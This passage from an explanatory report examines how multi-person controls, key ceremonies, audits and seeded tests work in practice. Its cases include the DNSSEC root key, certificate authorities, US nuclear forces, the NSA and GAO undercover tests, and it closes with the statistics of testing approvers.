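Davies's reply is convincing about the ceremony itself, which many people could watch, but it doesn't answer Warren's question about the period afterwards. Normally, staff who want to misuse the signing key have to recruit three outsiders or break into their boxes, which leaves damage. In April 2020, staff already had the keys to those boxes. Giving them to four employees protected against a lone thief, but not against an employer that instructed all four. As with Ronin's validators, there were as many keys as before but only one independent organisation behind them. The decision was still probably right, because if the operator had waited for the officers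 and run out of signatures, computers that check DNSSEC would have started to reject genuine addresses.

The operator also signed nine months of keys instead of three, so it wouldn't need another ceremony that year. Its policy normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. On 7 April it added an exception, which now requires approval from senior managers at both PTI and Verisign. Signing early is risky because a signature made in advance would still be valid if a thief later stole the Verisign key it covers. The operator therefore stored the later signatures and released them in stages. Pavez (2020) reported on 16 November that the last batch had gone to Verisign. The next ceremony, in February 2021, also covered nine months, and three-month signing resumed that October.

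Both sites are in the United States, so American travel restrictions could disrupt ceremonies at both. The officer who explained the key for APNIC worries that the US government could keep foreign officers out. A site in Geneva or Singapore would help, but Davies has warned that more sites would mean more places to defend, and that each would stand idle for longer between ceremonies, giving an intruder more time to work unnoticed. The Register (2020) asked whether it still made sense to fly people around the world. Holders could instead take part from home with shares of the key, but then nobody in the ceremony room could check what they were doing or whether someone was forcing them.

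### Replacing the hardware, the holders and the key

In April 2023 the operator learned that the manufacturer of its HSMs would discontinue them without a successor. The devices could not export the root key to another company's hardware. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* explains that changing supplier therefore meant creating a new root key. The operator had just generated one on the old devices and abandoned it unused.

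Setting up the new devices required far more people than using them. Three of the seven Culpeper officers are enough for routine work, but staff could make duplicate sets of credentials only when they made the originals, so the plan for the setup called for all seven officers and all seven recovery holders to attend in person.

The new HSMs also weakened two protections slightly. Cards for the old devices worked at only one site, whereas the new credentials are identical at both, so only the deposit box keys tie an officer to one building. The new model has a lower certification level and, unlike the old devices, cannot detect an attack on its case and erase the key while switched off. ICANN considers both changes acceptable, and notes that constant tamper detection depends on a battery that can fail. If thieves reached the HSMs, ICANN would respond the same way with either model.

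IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* lists no replacements among the 21 officers and recovery holders from 2018 to 2021, then 14 between May 2022 and November 2025. The pandemic explains part of the gap, since replacements were postponed at ceremony 41. A group that starts together, as this one did in 2010, also tends to retire together, so an organisation that wants to avoid losing its experience all at once should replace a few holders every year.

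The new root key, created in April 2024, first appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025. Computers that update automatically accept a new key only after detecting it there for 30 days. ICANN reported that by July 2026 more than 95% of the DNS servers that supplied data had accepted it. The new key replaced the old one on 11 October 2026, in the second such change ever.

Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that it was investigating reports of some affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The known problems were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* describes an administrator whose mail servers had stopped delivering some messages because the servers ran older software, and a user whose home router had only the old key. The operator plans to revoke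 the old key on 11 January 2027 and destroy it later that year. It will then generate another key, using a different signature method.

This change took two and a half years from the creation of the key to its first use. If somebody stole the root key, the operator would have to replace it much faster, which would cut off many computers that didn't yet have the new one. Soon after ceremony 41, Davies raised the idea of a standby key that computers would already trust. It would need its own safe, holders and ceremonies, preferably in a place that the same disaster couldn't affect.

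### Certificate authorities

Certificate authorities are companies and other organisations that vouch for websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site sends a certificate, and the browser accepts it if the signatures lead back to an authority it trusts. Most browsers trust dozens of authorities, and generally any of them can vouch for any site.

These authorities also hold key ceremonies. Industry rules require them to follow a script when creating a root key, to have a qualified auditor watch or to record the whole process on video, and to have at least two people back up or recover the key. They then keep the root key offline and use it to sign a few intermediate keys. Those stay connected to computers that issue certificates all day, because there are far too many certificates for people to approve one by one.

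In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google. The security firm Fox-IT found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that ran DigiNotar's certificate authorities. DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs, but the intruder didn't need to extract them, because an active HSM signs what its server sends. Somebody then used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran.

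DigiNotar discovered the intrusion in July and told neither the public nor the browser makers. The news came out at the end of August, after an Iranian user asked why his browser had rejected Gmail's certificate. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company was bankrupt within weeks.

In 2015, Symantec's own staff issued a certificate for google.com during an internal test, without Google's permission. It was an "extended validation" certificate, and industry rules already barred any one person from both validating and authorising that type. Symantec dismissed the employees responsible and at first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google quickly found more in the public record. Symantec then found another 164, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered.

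Google could check because of Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record certificates as authorities issue them. Like the video stream for the root key, the logs let outsiders check everyday certificates, but a website's owner can also search them automatically for its own name. The logs make it hard to use a false certificate for long without anyone noticing, though they don't prevent one from being issued. Google required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. After further problems, browsers stopped trusting Symantec's certificates, and Symantec sold its certificate business.

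A ceremony can also produce a bad result when everyone follows the script. In 2020 Ryan Sleevi, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, pointed out that several authorities had given intermediate certificates a permission they shouldn't have had. It let the holder declare that revoked certificates were still good, potentially including its own. Because root keys are kept offline, signing an intermediate certificate is normally a deliberate, supervised act. But witnesses who compare each step with the script will approve a mistake in the script, as Citibank's supervisors approved the wrong boxes. Revocation alone couldn't fix the problem, so authorities also had to destroy keys and prove they had done so.

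The DNS root has a similar weak point. The witnesses see which Verisign keys the root key signs, but not what Verisign later signs with them. An attacker who took over Verisign's signing system, or persuaded PTI to accept a false change to a country's entry, could publish a properly signed forgery without access to the safes.

### What witnesses and scripts add, and what they cost

A quorum prevents one person from acting alone, and witnesses let outsiders check that the right people were present instead of taking it on trust. Three officers and the staff could still collude, but they would have to do it on camera, or enter the building at another time and keep the entry from showing in the access logs or on the seals.

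A script gives witnesses something specific to check, such as the serial number on a bag, which helps when nearly every ceremony they watch goes correctly. Staff also have to record each departure from the script, which makes improvisation visible.

Publishing errors lets other people find weaknesses before an attacker does. Each root ceremony ends with a review, and one review led the operator to add a plastic shield that hides a memory card's contacts. The argument over ceremony 41 took place four weeks before the ceremony, while the plan could still change. Publication also helps attackers, since it reveals who the holders are and when they will meet. But the holders are poor targets for kidnappers, because their keys are useless without access to the building.

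Audits of the root key provide less assurance than their clean record suggests. ICANN (2024) announced the 14th consecutive audit without an exception. The audits cover 2020, when the operator revised its practice statement before letting staff stand in for the officers. An auditor who checks whether an organisation followed its rules may find nothing wrong after the organisation has relaxed them. Clean audits also can't show how many people have tried to steal the key.

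The main drawbacks of the ceremonies are the time they take and their inflexibility. ICANN starts planning each one six months ahead, and the operator's policy allows up to 30 days' notice even for an extra ceremony. Ceremony 41, which had a reduced agenda, was scheduled to last four and a half hours. For seven people, that is about 31 hours of work, not counting travel or preparation. That is a small effort four times a year for a key that much of the internet relies on, but a company that gave 50 approvals a day the same treatment would need about 200 people working full-time.

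## How well have nuclear forces and the NSA kept their own rules?

The people at a root key ceremony follow their rules on camera four times a year, but missile crews and data centre staff have to follow a two-person rule every day with few people watching. On almost any day, nothing bad would happen if they ignored it. The US Air Force and the NSA keep most of their security problems secret, but investigations, leaks and audits have revealed a good deal about how well their staff follow the rules.

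### The Two-Person Concept

The US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out the service's rule for nuclear weapons and their critical parts, known as the Two-Person Concept. Units have to identify "no-lone zones", where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. To count towards a team, each person must

- hold a certificate from the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens people for nuclear duties,
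- know the safety and security requirements of the task,
- be able to detect an incorrect act or unauthorised procedure promptly,
- have completed the required training, and
- have an assignment to that task.

A cook with a perfect security record therefore could not be paired with a missile technician. Team members must also step in immediately to stop a wrong act, and service members who fail to do so break military law.

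A violation occurs when a lone person in a no-lone zone has the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, even if they never touch it. Units must report these cases, so the Air Force should learn about weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Losing sight of a colleague is not automatically a violation. For example, in a group of three or more, one person may use a lavatory inside the zone as long as it gives no access to the weapon and the others know where that person is.

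A team may deviate from the rule if the safety rules for its weapon system allow it, or in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War exercises don't count as emergencies. Team members must report any deviation to a supervisor straight away, much as break-glass access is supposed to leave a record for review.

Some smaller provisions close gaps that have caused trouble elsewhere. A guard who controls entry to a zone can't form a team with someone inside it, and neither can two people with only interim certification form a team. The people who store tamper-evident seals can't install them, and an unqualified visitor needs two escorts.

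### The layers around the rule

The Personnel Reliability Program is meant to make each member of a team harder to corrupt. Screening covers medical and psychological history, drug and alcohol use, and past conduct. Supervisors and medical staff keep watching for problems afterward, and commanders can suspend someone from nuclear duties.

If two missile officers agreed to launch without an order, they would still need the second "vote" from outside their control centre and a code to unlock the missiles, which arrives with a genuine launch order. These safeguards are there because the separated key switches stop only an officer acting alone.

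Guards and barriers protect the crew from outsiders. In 2013 each underground launch centre controlled ten Minuteman missiles. According to CBS News' *4 Air Force officers punished for breaking nukes rules*, an Associated Press report, an intruder would have to get past armed patrols, cameras and a surface building that controls the lift. The blast door at the bottom of the shaft weighs several tons, and 12 steel pins hold it shut. Inspectors also visit each unit to test whether it follows the rules.

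### Six warheads leave Minot

In August 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours. It was retiring cruise missiles and flying them from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. Each B-52 bomber carried 12 missiles, on two racks of six called pylons. Before each flight, staff had to replace the nuclear warheads with dummies.

According to Spencer, Ludin and Nelson's *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2012), the mistake began when munitions staff replaced one of the scheduled pylons with another but did not properly coordinate the change. One of the original pylons therefore kept its nuclear warheads, and the handling crew collected it anyway. Minot stored nuclear and dummy warheads in the same buildings, and the only sure way to tell them apart was to look through a small window in each missile. Staff had once marked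 the difference with orange cones and several placards, but by 2007 they relied on a single sheet of paper, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* (2008).

Several people should still have caught the error. Baker (2007), in *Air Force Relieves Commanders Involved in Nuclear Weapons Incident*, gives the Pentagon's list of the checks they missed:

1. Crews in the storage area did not inspect all the pylons.
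2. The crew that hauled the pylon to the bomber did not inspect its missiles.
3. Minot's control centre did not look up the pylon's status in a database.
4. The bomber's navigator inspected only the pylon on the right wing, which carried the dummies.

Everyone believed that the missiles were harmless, so all four groups had the same reason to skip their checks. If each group had instead skipped its check one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would have skipped theirs on the same flight only once in 10,000 flights.

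The staff broke rules about inspecting missiles. The Air Force never applied the Two-Person Concept, with its certified teams and no-lone zones, because it used it only for weapons it knew were nuclear. If anyone had a chance to tamper with the missiles alone during those 36 hours, that met the definition of a violation, but nobody knew there was anything to report. A company that requires two approvals for "sensitive" files has the same problem if one person can label a file as ordinary.

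Some of the safeguards had already been dropped from the rules. Spencer and colleagues found that the Air Force had prohibited storing nuclear and non-nuclear missiles together until at least 1992, and that nobody had recorded when this changed. At some point in the previous ten years, somebody had also removed the warhead check from the loading crew's checklist, so the crew could have followed it perfectly and still loaded live warheads onto the bomber.

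Minot had passed all its previous inspections. Larry Welch, the retired general who led one of the reviews, told senators that inspectors had tested less and less over the years, until a pass no longer showed that a unit was ready for its mission. Repeated clean inspections had also given false reassurance at Punjab National Bank.

Officials said the weapons were "never unsecured", but Spencer and colleagues describe the bomber as sitting unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours. Both accounts can be true only if an ordinary parking area on an air base counts as secure storage for nuclear warheads. The Air Force apparently didn't think so, since it removed three colonels from command, temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties and withdrew the Minot bomb wing's certification.

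A handling crew at Barksdale found the warheads because it followed its checklist and looked through the missiles' windows. The crew had as much reason as anyone to assume the missiles were harmless.

The Air Force's supply system had made a similar mistake the year before. In 2006 a warehouse in Utah sent Taiwan four classified parts for nuclear missiles, labelled as helicopter batteries. Warehouse staff were supposed to open the container when it arrived, verify its contents and return a signed receipt. According to Spencer and colleagues, they didn't open it, and when its barcode failed to scan they picked a stock number themselves. The sender never asked about the missing receipt. This check also needed two parties, but it depended on the sender noticing that no receipt had come, which is easy to overlook. Taiwan noticed the error in January 2007 and had to ask repeatedly before the US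 government acknowledged it, more than a year later.

### Open doors and shared answers

Launch officers work 24-hour shifts in pairs. One may sleep while the other stays awake, but if the blast door is open, both must be awake and "capable of detecting an unauthorized act". CBS News describes two cases in 2013 in which a crew left the door open while one officer slept, one at Minot in April and one at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana in May.

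At Malmstrom, a maintenance worker found the deputy commander of the crew asleep with the door open and reported it. She denied it at first, then confessed and said her crew commander had encouraged her to lie. One of the Minot officers admitted doing the same thing "a few" times before without getting caught. The Air Force fined one officer in each crew and reprimanded or admonished the others.

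These were the only disciplinary cases of their kind in at least two years. The Air Force had 450 missiles, ten to a launch centre, so crews at its 45 centres would have worked about 33,000 shifts in two years. Two cases in that many shifts could mean that crews almost never broke the rule or that violations were rarely caught. If crews had broken the rule on 1% of shifts, there would have been about 330 violations, and the Air Force would have caught and punished fewer than one in a hundred. Officials told the Associated Press that there had been more violations than the two cases, though they gave no number.

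In January 2014 the Air Force disclosed that launch officers at Malmstrom had shared answers to a monthly proficiency test, some of them by text message. Investigators discovered this while looking into drug use. They implicated about 90 officers, nearly half of the base's launch crews, who had either cheated or known about it and not reported it. The pass mark was 90%, but many officers believed they needed a perfect score to get promoted.

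Launch officers who cheated on their tests did not break the two-person rule by doing so. But the rule depends on both officers being able to recognise a wrong procedure, and the tests are one way the Air Force checks that they can. Officers who copy each other's answers may also share the same mistakes. Air Force leaders said that the cheating had not endangered the missiles, and most launch officers passed when they retook the test. That result suggests that most of them knew the material, but it does not show that they would report one another.

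| Lapse | Rule broken | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|
| Minot flight, 2007 | Inspect the missiles before moving or flying them | A handling crew at the other base |
| Malmstrom blast door, 2013 | Keep both officers awake while the door is open | A maintenance worker |
| Malmstrom tests, 2014 | Take the test without help | Investigators looking into drugs |

No partner or close colleague raised the alarm in any of these cases. Launch crews spend whole days together underground, and reporting a partner for a nap could end a friend's career. The Two-Person Concept requires each team member to report the other's violations, but members seem to have been least likely to do so when the violation was small and convenient for both.

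### Did the other safeguards hold?

The Air Force said that neither open door had compromised the missiles' security, "due to the multiple safeguards and other protections in place". As far as anyone knows, this is true, because no intruder reached either launch centre, and one who had would still have lacked the outside vote and the unlock code.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who wanted to retire these missiles, told the Associated Press that an intruder might steal secret codes instead of trying to launch anything, a danger the outer layers don't remove. After such a theft, the Pentagon might have to cancel and reissue codes across the arsenal, which could leave the president unable to launch strategic weapons for some time.

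The Air Force's defence could also excuse a lapse at any layer of security. An officer might leave the blast door open because there are guards upstairs, while the guards relax because they are relying on the door. Each may be right that a single lapse does no harm, but at Minot four groups made this kind of assumption about the same missiles.

Three years before the Minot flight, Scott Sagan had warned that extra guards might make nuclear sites less secure. Two of his mechanisms fit the Air Force's lapses closely. The handling crew and the navigator seem to have relied on others, and the open doors look like the riskier behaviour that he expected from people who feel well protected. His other mechanism, the added guard who turns out to be the thief, does not appear in these cases, but a similar betrayal happened in India in 1984, when two of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's own bodyguards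 shot her dead.

Whether the danger of hiring a traitor outweighs the benefit of more guards depends on whether the main threat comes from outsiders or insiders. Suppose a site has 20 guards, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a traitor who could defeat the site's security alone. Doubling the number of guards would halve the risk from outsiders but nearly double the risk from traitors.

| Risk from outsiders with 20 guards | Total risk with 20 guards | Total risk with 40 guards |
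|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 4.9% |
| 10% | 11.8% | 8.7% |

More guards make the first site less safe and the second one safer. These inputs are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate. But if the 40 guards work in 20 fixed pairs under a two-person rule, and a traitor can do nothing without a partner's help, the chance that any pair contains two traitors is only about 0.002%. Sagan's argument about treacherous guards is therefore a much better reason to apply a two-person rule to the guards themselves than to avoid adding more of them.

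The rule does less to counter the other two mechanisms, and may even strengthen them, since a partner is one more person to rely on. Sagan's critics have a better answer on these. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, where overlapping checks seemed to contribute to very good safety records. Staff there trained constantly, and junior people could challenge their seniors. When Sagan criticised this work in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man, because the Berkeley group had described how some organisations managed to work safely and had never promised that enough redundancy would prevent accidents.

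Sagan replied that organisations hide their near misses, even from themselves, so a good record may partly reflect poor reporting. The blast door cases support him on this point. But redundancy also worked in 2007, though late, because staff at Barksdale checked missiles that staff at Minot had supposedly checked already. An extra check helps if the person doing it acts as though nobody else has looked. Training and discipline can encourage that, but the Air Force had let both decline. By the time of the flight, the standard course for new B-52 crews included no practice flights for the nuclear mission.

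### Two-person access at the NSA

The Air Force has had decades to make its two-person rule a habit, but the NSA had to introduce one quickly after Edward Snowden, who had used at least one colleague's credentials, leaked its documents in 2013. The agency drew up 40 security measures, including two-person access to data centres and machine rooms. Its director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, but that month the agency told Congress it had completed 34.

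In August 2016 the Department of Defense Inspector General reported on seven of the NSA's most important measures for controlling people with special access. The agency had fully carried out two, partly carried out two, including two-person access, and not effectively carried out the other three. Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three of them, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys. Much of the report's section on two-person access is still secret, so it is unclear how often people could enter a room alone.

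An unlocked rack matters even if two people must enter the room together. One of them may have no business with a particular server and could plug something into it while the other looks away. Under the Air Force's definition, a lone person's *opportunity* to tamper would be enough for a violation, and a locked rack removes many such opportunities.

The inspector general blamed the NSA's approach. The agency had no overall strategy and no agreed way to tell whether a measure was complete, and it had reported some measures as complete when they were only partly done. One goal was to reduce the number of people with privileged access, meaning powers beyond those of ordinary users, but the NSA did not know how many there had been before the leak. It withdrew some users' privileged access, made them reapply, and counted the result as a reduction, but the number then rose steadily.

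The NSA accepted the recommendations but considered its progress "a good news story". It pointed out that it had acted fast in an emergency, across a huge network that it could not switch off, and that no plan could remove every insider threat. The auditors agreed that there had been an emergency, but that was a weaker excuse by 2016 than it had been in 2013. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* listed two-person access among the steps the agency had implemented without mentioning that the auditors called it partial, which made the result look better than it was.

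The NSA's inspector general repeatedly found that the agency had not properly implemented two-person access at data centres and equipment rooms. The finding appeared in a report covering the period to March 2018, according to Naked Security's *NSA hasn’t closed security windows Snowden climbed through*, and Defense One (2019) reported it again the next year. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) still listed it as a significant outstanding problem. So did the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), which runs to March of that year, almost nine years after Snowden's leak.

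These reports don't give the number of rooms inspected or the number that failed, so their wording could describe a few sites that kept failing or a problem across the whole agency. The NSA could also have made progress that the reports don't show, if inspectors visited different places each time and found fewer faults at each. The reports do show that the NSA had not fully applied a two-person rule to its own server rooms in that time, despite a large budget, a clear motive and repeated reminders from Congress and its auditors.

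Staffing may be part of the reason. In 2021 the inspector general examined a different two-person check, on the rules that determine which collection sites receive the agency's surveillance targets. The NSA didn't have enough people to do the check consistently. A rule against entering a server room alone similarly requires a second qualified person for every repair, including overnight repairs.

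Two-person access to server rooms would also have restricted Snowden only partly, because systems administrators can do much of their server work remotely. The NSA planned to cover remote work with an extra authentication step for administrators, but in 2016 the auditors found that it had not extended this to all of them. The inspector general also reported in 2022 that one system certified to hold sensitive surveillance data had failed to send its automatic logs to the agency's central auditing system for about 18 months. About six months of those logs no longer existed anywhere.

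The public can no longer tell whether the NSA has fixed the two-person problem found in its server rooms, because the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023) lists old recommendations only by date and reference number. The agency could publish how many rooms its inspectors checked each year and how many failed, without naming any of them. Outsiders could then see whether compliance was improving, and the figures would be of very little help to a thief. The same report also describes a senior executive who gave an assistant the passwords to a classified account to do administrative work.

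## How can an organisation test whether approvers really look?

An inspector can't tell from an approval log whether anyone read the requests, even if the approval rate is near 100%. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is malicious. An approver who examines every request and stops only the malicious ones approves 99.99% of requests, while one who never reads anything approves 100%, so their records differ by about one entry in every 10,000.

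An organisation can tell these two approvers apart with seeded requests, which are bad requests it plants deliberately. Because it knows how many it planted, it can work out a miss rate.

### A fictitious medical device

In the United States, many medical experiments on people need approval from an ethics board. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested three of these boards. Its investigators invented a company, a researcher and a product to help women heal after surgery. They forged the researcher's CV and medical licence and sent the boards a plan to test the product on patients (Kutz 2009, *Human Subjects Research*).

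Two boards rejected the plan. An employee of one called it "junk", and a member of the other called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The third board, a company called Coast IRB, approved it 7–0.

Coast's earlier record could not have shown whether its members were careful. According to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), the record of a 2009 hearing, Coast's documents listed 356 proposals over five years, all of them approved, with one dissent in 2,492 votes. Coast's chief executive disputed the figures and said that internal audits had later overturned some approvals. A perfect approval rate could also mean that sponsors sent Coast only sound proposals.

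Coast approved a dangerous proposal for a fictitious product, and the hearing revealed how. A doctor who reviewed the plan asked whether the government had cleared the product, as GAO falsely claimed. Nobody followed this up, and the doctor told the board that the answer wouldn't change the recommendation. The chair relied on that recommendation and voted yes without reading the full plan. Five months later, when the committee asked for documents, Coast's staff worked out within hours that the study was a sham.

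GAO deliberately chose boards with light paperwork, so one approval out of three doesn't mean that a third of all ethics boards would have approved the plan. One test per board is also weak evidence of how each would handle the next bad proposal. None of the three boards questioned the forged CV or licence, so the two that rejected the plan might still have approved a better one from the same impostor.

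### Fake companies and radioactive material

GAO has also tested the controls on radioactive material, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and many states license. In the test described in GAO's *Nuclear Security*, investigators obtained a genuine NRC licence for a company that existed only on paper. They then altered the licence to remove the limit on how much the company could buy. PBS News Hour (2007) reported that a second application, in Maryland, failed because state inspectors insisted on visiting the company's premises.

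For a test it reported in 2016, GAO set up three companies and leased empty premises for each. Regulators refused two of them a licence. In the third case, according to Exchange Monitor, the official accepted GAO's assurances that the company would build facilities and hire staff later. NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation* explains that GAO used the licence to order from one supplier, then altered the licence and ordered from another. Both suppliers were ready to deliver, but GAO did not buy the material. The two orders together would have put it in a more dangerous category.

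In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office bypassed the regulators and sent counterfeit licences directly to suppliers of radioactive material. Two suppliers accepted the orders and a third recognised the forgery, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

Stricter licensing would not have stopped the counterfeits, because the suppliers were supposed to verify the licences. A company that tests only its approvers could likewise miss a server that accepts forged approvals, so some tests should cover the whole route to the asset.

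### False weapons at the airport

Airports run seeded tests all day. Their X-ray software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag and records whether the screener notices. This gives screeners practice and feedback on targets they would otherwise rarely see, and people tend to miss rare targets. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of the inserted images. European Union rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before returning to work if their score is too low.

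Undercover tests at US airports had far worse results. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that testers got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to officials who had seen the findings. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) cited a source who said that screeners, their equipment or their procedures failed more than half the time in later tests. The government classifies the official results.

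These figures measure different skills. An inserted image tests whether someone already studying a screen can recognise a weapon. An undercover tester can also try to get past the body scanner, the pat-down or a tired employee. A high score on inserted images is therefore poor evidence that the whole checkpoint works.

Who runs the tests can also affect whether the results are reliable. In 2019 GAO found that a separate inspection office at the US airport screening agency produced sound results, but that staff who tested their own airports might be compromising their results by the way they ran the tests. People who test their own colleagues may be tempted to warn them or to choose a disguise that is easy to spot.

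### Do people learn from failing a test?

The most familiar seeded test in offices is simulated phishing. An employer sends staff a fake malicious email, and anyone who clicks the link usually sees a page of training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, examined whether the training works. UC San Diego Health randomly assigned 19,789 employees to one of four kinds of training or to none, and each employee received one fake email a month for eight months.

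The trained groups' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower on average. The choice of email mattered much more, with 1.8% of recipients clicking on a message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on one about vacation policy. Over the eight months, 56% of employees clicked at least once.

Few employees had read the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail a later test, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

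Other large studies are similarly discouraging. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training after a failed test did not help and may have made people more susceptible. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about training at an American financial technology firm. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 4,554 employees, found that a simple warning about consequences worked as well as a training page, and concluded that the benefit came from the reminder. Neither rewards for reporting phishing nor compulsory training for the most susceptible employees added any benefit.

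By contrast, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports that failures fell by 52% within six to eight months of regular tests with immediate feedback. But failures can also fall because the test emails get easier, and part of this fall coincided with a holiday period when about a quarter of employees were away in any given week. The San Diego comparison of trained and untrained employees is stronger evidence.

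People who fail one test are more likely to fail the next. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake-email campaigns at a university. Of those who clicked on one fake email, 20% also clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of this persistence reflected lasting differences between people. Even after allowing for those differences, clicking and seeing the training page seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. One possible reason is that failing without consequences emboldens some people.

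Approving a request is more deliberate than clicking a link, so approvers may learn more from their mistakes than these employees did, but an organisation shouldn't count on it. Seeded requests are more useful for finding faults in the process than for training approvers. If approvers keep missing a false destination because the screen hides it, a screen that shows it clearly will probably help more than a training page.

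### How many seeded requests are enough?

Approvers who catch all 30 seeded requests in a test could still have a true miss rate well above zero. If they miss a fraction q of bad requests, and each result is independent, the chance that they catch all n seeded requests is (1 – q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of q that makes this chance 5%. Any higher miss rate would produce a perfect score less than one time in 20. Unless the test is small, the bound is close to 3/n, which is about 10% for 30 requests.

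| Seeded requests, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If approvers catch all 30 test requests, the result supports only the claim that they miss fewer than about 10% of such requests. If they miss one, the bound rises to about 15%.

The bound also applies only to the kind of request tested. The San Diego results varied seventeenfold between emails, so an organisation that plants only obvious fakes can get an excellent score and still learn little about whether approvers would catch subtler ones.

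A team's average can also hide a careless member. If ten approvers share 30 seeded requests, each sees three, and someone who misses half of seeded requests on average still has a one in eight chance of catching all three. At 50 requests a day, with one in every 200 seeded, a team needs about 120 working days to collect 30 results, and testing individuals properly takes much longer.

### Do two approvers miss the same requests?

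A seeded test can also measure whether a second approver adds as much protection as the p² formula predicts. If each of two approvers misses 20% of bad requests and their misses are independent, 4% should get past both. Suppose 12 out of 100 seeded requests get past both. If the misses were independent, a result that bad would occur less than once in 1,000 tests. The second approver is missing 60% of the requests that the first one missed, so the two tend to miss the same kinds of bad request.

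To measure this, the organisation has to send every seeded request to both approvers, even if the first refuses it. In many systems a refusal ends the request, so the second approver would see only the requests that the first had missed, and the organisation would not learn how often the second misses requests that the first catches.

Two approvers can have a high joint miss rate even if neither relies on the other. Suppose half of the seeded requests are easy and nobody misses them, while each approver independently misses 40% of the hard ones. Each misses 20% overall, but 8% get past both, twice the 4% that their overall miss rates seem to predict. Separating the results for easy and hard requests would reveal this. To test for reliance, the organisation can hide the first approver's decision from the second for a random half of the seeded requests. If the second approver catches more when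 the decision is hidden, the organisation should always hide it.

### A test for access to sensitive files

Suppose a company requires two approvals before an engineer can open a folder of confidential files. The test team should start with real requests from the past year and change one important detail in each, because a request written from scratch may look odd for reasons unrelated to the test. Changing different details tests different parts of the review.

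| Change to a real request | What a miss suggests |
|---|---|
| The reason cites a project that has ended | Approvers don't compare the reason with other records |
| The engineer needs one file but asks for the whole folder | Approvers don't notice the scope, or the screen hides it |
| The script also sends data to an outside address | Approvers can't read the code, or don't try |
| The engineer named in the request is on holiday | Approvers don't contact the person who is asking |

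The team should also send some requests that look equally unusual but are legitimate. Otherwise an approver who refused everything would get a perfect score. A relevant question should count as a catch, since careful approvers usually begin by asking one. GAO gave up on two of the ethics boards because it couldn't answer their questions.

The server should refuse to run a seeded request even after both approvers accept it, and the request should point to decoy files in case the block fails. A real thief may claim to have been running a test, so the testing team should register a hash of each seeded request in advance with someone outside the team. The company can then treat any bad request without a registered hash as an attack.

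Very few people should know which requests are seeded. Two members of the audit department could run the test, with permission from the engineers whose names they use. Neither should be an approver or manage one. One of them has to be reachable at all times, because an approver who catches a seeded request may start an emergency response that somebody needs to call off.

Missing a single test request should not affect anyone's pay or job. An approver who catches 90% of bad requests has a 65% chance of missing at least one in ten, so a company that punished the first miss would punish most of its good approvers within ten tests each. The same approver would miss five or more in only about one of every 600 sets of ten tests, so a result that bad may justify consequences. Even then, the company should first find out whether the approver had too many requests or too little information.

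After each test, the approver should get a sentence or two explaining what was wrong with the request. The test team should report the results to management by type of request, including the joint miss rate and the number of legitimate requests that approvers refused.

### Will approvers recognise the tests?

In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 airport screeners rated a sample of 600 images of the kind that software inserts to test whether screeners notice weapons. They judged that 34% looked artificial or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it placed the weapon in a bag.

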